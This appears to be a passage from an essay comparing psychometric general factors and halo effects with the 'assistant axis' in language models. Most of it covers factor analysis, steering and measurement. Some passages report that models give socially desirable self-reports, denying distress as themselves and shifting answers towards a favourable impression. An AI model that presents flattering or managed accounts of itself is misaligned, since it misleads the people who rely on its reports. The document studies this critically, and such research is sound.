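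Borsboom and colleagues made this point about unobserved variables in general. A difference in g might cause a difference between two people's scores, but a model fitted to such differences provides no evidence about a process within an individual. To support a claim about that process, researchers have to include it in the model and measure people repeatedly. Weinberger later objected that an unobserved variable can be a cause only if it acts within an individual. In *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom (2017) credits Weinberger's argument with spelling out the strong assumptions on which these models depend.

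The problem extends beyond intelligence testing. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) describe a long-standing division between psychologists who study general mechanisms and those who study individual differences. They argue that joining the two approaches requires models of how cognition works and develops.

This gap is narrower for a language model, because all its characters run on the same network. A ghost and a consultant are two states of one system, whereas two people have separate brains. Steering also meets Weinberger's demand more directly than any evidence for g does, because it changes a quantity within a single model and affects that model's behaviour.

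Lu and colleagues found their first component by comparing averages for different roles. It therefore describes how characters differ from one another, but a single character could vary in another way from one reply to the next. A consultant's replies, for example, might range mainly from brief to detailed, with little movement along the assistant axis. Researchers could test this by subtracting a role's average from each reply given in that role and running the analysis on what remains. If the assistant axis was among the leading components for many roles, it would describe variation within characters as well as between them. Models do drift along the axis in long conversations, but this may not be the main way their characters change.

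Unlike Spearman's pupils, the roles were not drawn from a natural population. Spearman tested the 24 oldest children at a village school in Berkshire without selecting among them, so his figures described real pupils, however few. Lu and colleagues developed their 275 roles with another language model. The proportion of variance along the first component therefore describes only that list, unlike the spread of heights in a country, which has a value whether or not anyone measures it. Researchers could come closer to a population by sampling speakers from the pretraining text or replies from ordinary chats. The two samples might give different first components, since pretraining text includes fiction, where characters such as ghosts and pirates are much more common than in most chats.

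## The general factor of personality and socially desirable answers

Psychologists have had a similar argument about personality, with the added difficulty that people can fake answers to a personality questionnaire more easily than they can fake the ability to solve a puzzle. If people differ in how favourably they describe themselves, their scores on all the desirable traits, such as being calm and hard-working, will rise and fall together. The assistant axis raises the same worry. When Lu and colleagues repeated their analysis with traits, the Assistant's end of the first component had words of praise such as "calm" and "supportive", and the other end had words such as "petty" and "bitter".

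### The case for one factor

In 2007, the psychologist Janek Musek proposed that the Big Five share one general factor, after testing three groups of people with three different questionnaires. Someone high on this factor is emotionally stable, agreeable, conscientious, outgoing and open. In *The General Factor of Personality* (2017), Musek calls it the scientific counterpart of the everyday distinction between a "good" and a "difficult" personality. He places two broad factors between the general factor and the Big Five. Stability covers agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism, and Plasticity covers extraversion and openness.

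Rushton and Irwing soon reported the same factor in several other questionnaires, and van der Linden and colleagues published a meta-analysis of the correlations in 2010. In *Is there a Meaningful General Factor of Personality?*, van der Linden, Dunkel and Wu (2021) estimated that the factor explains 20% to 60% of the variance in the underlying traits, depending on questionnaire and sample. They think it reflects social effectiveness or emotional intelligence. If two people are equally prone to anxiety, the one who manages emotions better will show less of it and score lower on neuroticism. The same skill would make that person seem friendlier, more reliable and less rigid, which would improve their other scores too.

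The percentages reported for the general factor measure different things. *A methodological critique of claims for a general factor of personality* (Revelle and Wilt, 2010) gives the first component's share of the variance in Musek's three data sets as 50%, 42% and 45%. Five uncorrelated traits would give 20%. Rushton and Irwing reported 54% in data from 6,412 people, but that is a share of the variance in two intermediate factors, Stability and Plasticity. The general factor accounted for only 16% of the variance in the five trait scores, because the intermediate factors leave most of that variance unexplained. In a web survey of 628,640 people, the corresponding figures were 57% and 15%.

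Some of the reported factors also depend heavily on one trait. In Rushton and Irwing's *A General Factor of Personality in the Comrey Personality Scales* (2009), the general factor of one questionnaire loads 0.95 on flexibility and between 0.36 and 0.49 on three other traits. Flexibility accounts for nearly two thirds of the sum of the four squared loadings, so "flexibility" would be a fairly accurate name for the factor.

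### The same first component from different structures

The previous section showed that positive correlations are enough to produce a large first component. Revelle and Wilt add that the measures need not all share a common factor. They constructed four sets of six measures, with an average correlation of 0.3 in each. In the first set, every pair correlates equally. In the others, the measures form two groups of three, with stronger correlations within the groups than between them.

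| Correlation within groups | Correlation between groups | First component's share | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 42% | 0.72 |
| 0.45 | 0.20 | 42% | 0.48 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 42% | 0.24 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 42% | 0 |

Saturation, which psychologists write as ω<sub>h</sub>, is the proportion of the variance in people's total scores that comes from a factor common to all the measures. For these examples it is

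saturation = (number of measures)² × correlation between groups / variance of the total score

The total score has a variance of 15 in all four sets, so the value in the second row is 36 × 0.2 / 15 = 0.48. In the last row, the two groups are uncorrelated, but the first component is as large as in the first row.

The first component explains an average of 42% of the variance in the actual personality data used to claim a general factor, and 44% in actual tests of mental ability. But general factor saturation averages 0.38 for personality and 0.73 for ability. Revelle and Wilt conclude that there is no general factor of personality "that is worth talking about."

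Musek replies that the factor is comparable in strength to general intelligence, and that test designers have weakened it by discarding questions that relate to more than one trait. In 13 data sets from different countries, Musek found saturations of 0.48 to 0.76 with three intermediate factors, but only 0.25 to 0.67 with two. In a Pakistani sample, the figure fell from 0.64 to 0.32. Revelle and Wilt had warned about this. Five trait scores give only ten correlations, which are too few to determine three intermediate factors, and with two factors the saturation depends on further assumptions. The higher figures are therefore weak support for Musek's reply.

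Low saturation also makes it hard to say what the factor is. If the measures predict a proportion R² of the variance in a factor, two versions of the factor can fit the data equally well and correlate as low as 2R² − 1. The average R² is 0.75 for ability, so two versions of general intelligence must correlate at 0.50 or more. For personality it is 0.40, so two equally good versions of the general factor could correlate at −0.20. This is a more severe form of the identifiability problem from the discussion of steering vectors.

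Personality traits also have no natural direction, unlike test scores, where higher is always better. Revelle and Wilt simulated 24 questions spread evenly around a circle, which have two independent dimensions and a saturation of zero. Reversing the scoring of half the questions raised the saturation to 0.72. Similarly, the cosines between the Big Five vectors from language models were all positive only after neuroticism was reversed. That is still some evidence of overlap, because if the signs of the ten cosines were independent coin tosses, reversing traits could make them all positive only one time in 64.

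### Favourable self-description

The main rival explanation is that the general factor reflects how favourably people describe themselves. Replication Index's *When Personality Psychologists Are High* (2019) credits DeYoung with strong evidence for this in 2006, from a study that compared several methods of measuring the same people. Anusic and colleagues then built the bias into a formal model as a "halo" factor. In its simplest form, the idea is

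score on a trait = actual level of the trait + halo

Suppose the Big Five are independent but halo accounts for 20% of the variance in each score. All ten correlations between the scores will be 0.2, and the first component will account for 36% of the variance, even though people's behaviour has no general factor.

Musek tested this explanation by adjusting the correlations for people's scores on a social desirability scale. In the published tables, with neuroticism reversed, the average correlation falls only from 0.23 to 0.20, and the first component's share of the variance only from about 40% to 37%. However, adjusting for an imperfect measure of bias removes only part of the bias. If halo causes all of a 0.25 correlation between two traits, and the desirability scale correlates with halo at 0.6, the adjustment still leaves a correlation of 0.18.

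Rewording the questions is a more direct test. In 2009, Bäckström and colleagues rewrote questionnaire items in more neutral language, and the general factor became smaller. *Five-Factor Personality Inventories Have a Competence-Related Higher-Order Factor Due to Item Phrasing* compares a questionnaire worded in terms of competence with one that avoids such wording. The first component accounts for 45% of the variance with the competence wording and 37% without it, which correspond to average correlations between the five traits of about 0.31 and 0.21. Van der Linden and colleagues point out that neutral wording has never made the factor disappear.

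They also argue that a mere bias in self-description would not be visible to other people or affect how someone does at work. Several studies have found that self-ratings and ratings by others overlap substantially on the general factor. Critics reply that the overlap vanishes after controlling for agreement on each of the Big Five. Van der Linden and colleagues reasonably object that this removes the general factor along with the specific traits, since it is supposed to be present in all of them. The factor also predicts job performance, leadership and delinquency. Extraversion's correlation with job performance falls from 0.15 to −0.01 once the general factor is removed.

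These results make pure flattery an unlikely explanation, but they don't establish a single cause. As with general intelligence, a sum of several separate traits could produce the same evidence. Controlling for that sum could eliminate extraversion's correlation with performance even if conscientiousness were the only trait that affected performance. Supervisors' performance ratings may also be biased by a halo effect, although this can't explain results from objective measures. The general factor of personality is probably partly bias and partly a real tendency for desirable traits to go together, and the evidence for a common cause is weaker than it is for general intelligence. *The seductive beauty of latent variable models* (Revelle, 2024) still lists it among the factors that psychologists have been too quick to treat as real.

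### What questionnaires measure in language models

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 language models 45 human questionnaires on personality, emotion, values and well-being, one item at a time. For each questionnaire, they scored the models on the main dimension along which their answers differed, instead of using the usual scoring. They then ran a principal component analysis on the 45 scores. The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance and the second for 12.0%. The first correlated more strongly than 0.5, in either direction, with 32 of the 45 scores.

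The scoring method may have enlarged the first component. If some habit of answering affects every questionnaire, taking the strongest dimension from each will tend to select that habit and discard the rest. The researchers note that the 47.1% is a share of the variance in these summary scores, not in all the answers.

To find out what the component measures, the researchers asked the models to answer again as a typical human would. The models' answers then differed less from one another on certain items, including ones about imagery, inner speech and empathy. A score based on those items correlated at 0.864 with the first component, though some correlation was likely anyway because both measures use the same original answers. Three psychology students who didn't know the hypothesis also rated 289 items on six properties, such as how much each item concerned inner life and how socially desirable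 it was to agree with it. Models high on the component tended to agree more with items about inner life (a standardised coefficient of 0.233) and less with socially desirable items (−0.406).

Models with high scores tend to claim feelings, including unflattering ones, while those with low scores tend to deny them and give respectable answers. The researchers call this the Pinocchio dimension. The six properties together explain 22.1% of the variance in how strongly the items are associated with the component, which leaves most of the variation between items unexplained. The figure is not a share of the differences between models.

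Claims of inner experience can be flattering or unflattering, so the component isn't simply a scale from good to bad. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, divides it into two dimensions. Dimension A covers claims that developers would consider unsafe, such as distress, loss of control or a wish for power. Dimension B covers claims of an inner life that developers permit, such as warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning. The researchers wrote three versions of their questionnaire that shared no wording and gave them to 41 of the original models. Scores for the same dimension correlated at 0.84 across versions, compared with 0.27 for different dimensions.

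They then tested 206 open-weight models, including 67 base models paired with their post-trained versions. Post-training affected A and B differently, even though a single component had combined them. It raised B in 62 of the 67 pairs, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. It raised A by only 0.04 on average, but the effect ranged from −0.39 to +0.41 across developers. Larger post-trained models tended to score lower on A, although size made almost no difference among base models.

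Many models with low A scores can describe distress but don't report it as their own. In the first round, the quarter of models with the lowest A scores rated their agreement with statements of distress at 0.19 when answering as themselves and 0.47 when answering as a human. For the quarter with the highest scores, the ratings were 0.54 and 0.58. The researchers compare this to socially desirable responding by proxy, in which whoever prepared the training data manages the impression the model gives.

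### One component in conversations

A general component also appears when one model scores another's behaviour. For *CoMPASS*, a benchmark for how chatbots respond to users' growing emotional attachment, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) ran 800 conversations with eight models. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, played the user and in most conversations became gradually more attached. Claude and GPT-5.2 then separately scored each reply for seven signs of what the researchers call parasocial behaviour, such as returning affection or presenting the chatbot as a substitute for friends.

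All seven signs load positively on the first component, at 0.30 to 0.44 (equal loadings would each be 0.38). The second component separates encouraging dependence from accepting that the chatbot is a person. Singh and colleagues say the first component confirms the validity of their overall score. But positive loadings show only that the signs tend to occur together, and a halo effect could contribute to this, since a judge who finds a reply generally clingy may raise all seven scores. The two judges did use the scale differently. Claude gave the lowest score to 52.4% of turns and GPT-5.2 to only 8.9%. Correlating one judge's score for affection with the other judge's score for dependence would remove any halo effect specific to one judge.

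The component also combines differences between models with differences between replies from the same model. Average scores ranged from 0.139 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.987 for an older Grok model. If one developer has trained its chatbot to avoid all seven behaviours and another hasn't, the behaviours will correlate across the whole data set even if they vary independently within each chatbot.

The questionnaire studies compare one model with another, and the benchmark compares conversations from several models. Neither compares the characters that a single network can play, which the assistant axis describes, so both are limited in what they can tell us about characters. For instance, a developer could train a model to deny feelings and sound respectable, while the pirate and ghost characters it can play still differed from each other in some other way.

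Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, steered each of 14 models separately along Big Five directions. Steering one trait also shifted others, but not in the pattern of Stability and Plasticity found in people. The human general factor is therefore a poor guide to which traits will change together in a model.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, had nine models answer a personality questionnaire as each of 50 invented people. They based the correlations between these people's traits on van der Linden and colleagues' 2010 meta-analysis. They told each model to answer once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, the second instruction consistently shifted answers far towards the desirable end. The shifts were much smaller when the models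 had to choose between two statements that were equally desirable but described different traits. These choices still reflected most of the differences between the invented people, so within one model, the desirability of an answer can be at least partly separated from the traits it describes.

### Praise and blame on the assistant axis

The trait-based version of the assistant axis could partly reflect how desirable the traits are, for either of two reasons. The list of traits may rarely have paired a desirable trait with an equally desirable opposite. "Calm" and "edgy", for example, differ both in behavior and in how much we approve of it, and if most of the list is like this, a principal component analysis can't separate the two. Alternatively, the network itself may represent approval. Post-training rewards replies that people or other models rate highly, so the Assistant could be partly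 defined by being praiseworthy.

Several of the earlier findings count against the axis being a simple scale from good to bad. The bards and hermits at the far end of the role-based analysis are odd but not wicked. An axis of moral goodness should also put the angel and the demon at opposite ends, and this one does not. In Qwen3-32B, the contrast between benevolent and callous traits appears mainly on the third trait component. Steering away from the Assistant makes harmful answers only slightly more common.

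The axis could still reflect a narrower kind of approval, for characters suited to helping with ordinary work. Engineers and analysts are no better than angels, but they are more competent in ways an employer might value. Llama's trait component is harder to explain as a difference in style alone, because it separates supportive characters from petty ones. The most plausible reading at present is that the axis combines a descriptive difference, between measured and expressive characters, with approval of the qualities developers want in an assistant.

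### Peabody's test

The psychologist Dean Peabody devised a way to separate description from evaluation in the 1960s. He used sets of four words in which two describe similar behaviour but differ in approval, and the other two do the same for the opposite behaviour:

| | Careful with money | Free with money |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | thrifty | generous |
| Blame | stingy | extravagant |

"Thrifty" and "stingy" are alike in description, while "thrifty" and "generous" are alike in evaluation. If we know where each trait lies on an axis, we can calculate both effects:

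description = (thrifty + stingy − generous − extravagant) / 2
evaluation = (thrifty + generous − stingy − extravagant) / 2

Suppose the four traits lie on the axis at 4 for thrifty, 2 for stingy, 1 for generous and −1 for extravagant. The descriptive effect is (4 + 2 − 1 + 1) / 2 = 3, and the evaluative effect is (4 + 1 − 2 + 1) / 2 = 2. The axis depends on both, but more on how the character treats money than on whether we approve. An axis that measured only approval would put thrifty and generous together at one end.

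For the assistant axis, suitable sets might be methodical, pedantic, spontaneous and erratic, or calm, cold, passionate and hysterical. Researchers would have a model show each trait while answering the same questions, then project the average activation for each trait onto the axis. They should use dozens of sets, because a single word may have associations of its own. They would also need people to check that the two words of praise in each set are equally favourable and the two words of blame equally unfavourable. Okada and colleagues' procedure for matching statements would help, because it kept the statements in every pair within 0.18 points of each other in desirability on a scale from 1 to 9.

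The same sets would make steering more informative. The axis is mainly descriptive if a push towards the Assistant makes a model both more methodical and more pedantic, and mainly evaluative if the push makes it less pedantic and less erratic. Researchers could also repeat the principal component analysis on a list with equal numbers of favourable traits at the calm and edgy ends, to see whether the first component still runs from calm to edgy.

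Training may keep a model from fully showing unfavourable traits, which could bias the result. If a character meant to be pedantic comes out as merely methodical, the pedantic and methodical characters will have similar positions on the axis, and the evaluative effect will look too small. The judge would therefore have to discard replies that lack the fault as well as those that lack the described behaviour.

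Steering along the axis changes what the model does, whereas halo in a human questionnaire may affect only how people fill in the form. A strongly evaluative result would therefore not make the axis the kind of artefact that halo can be. If later layers use a representation of approval to shape many different replies, that representation could even be the common cause of the Assistant's traits. To show this, researchers would have to steer along an evaluative direction built from the balanced sets and see whether the model became more like the Assistant as a whole.
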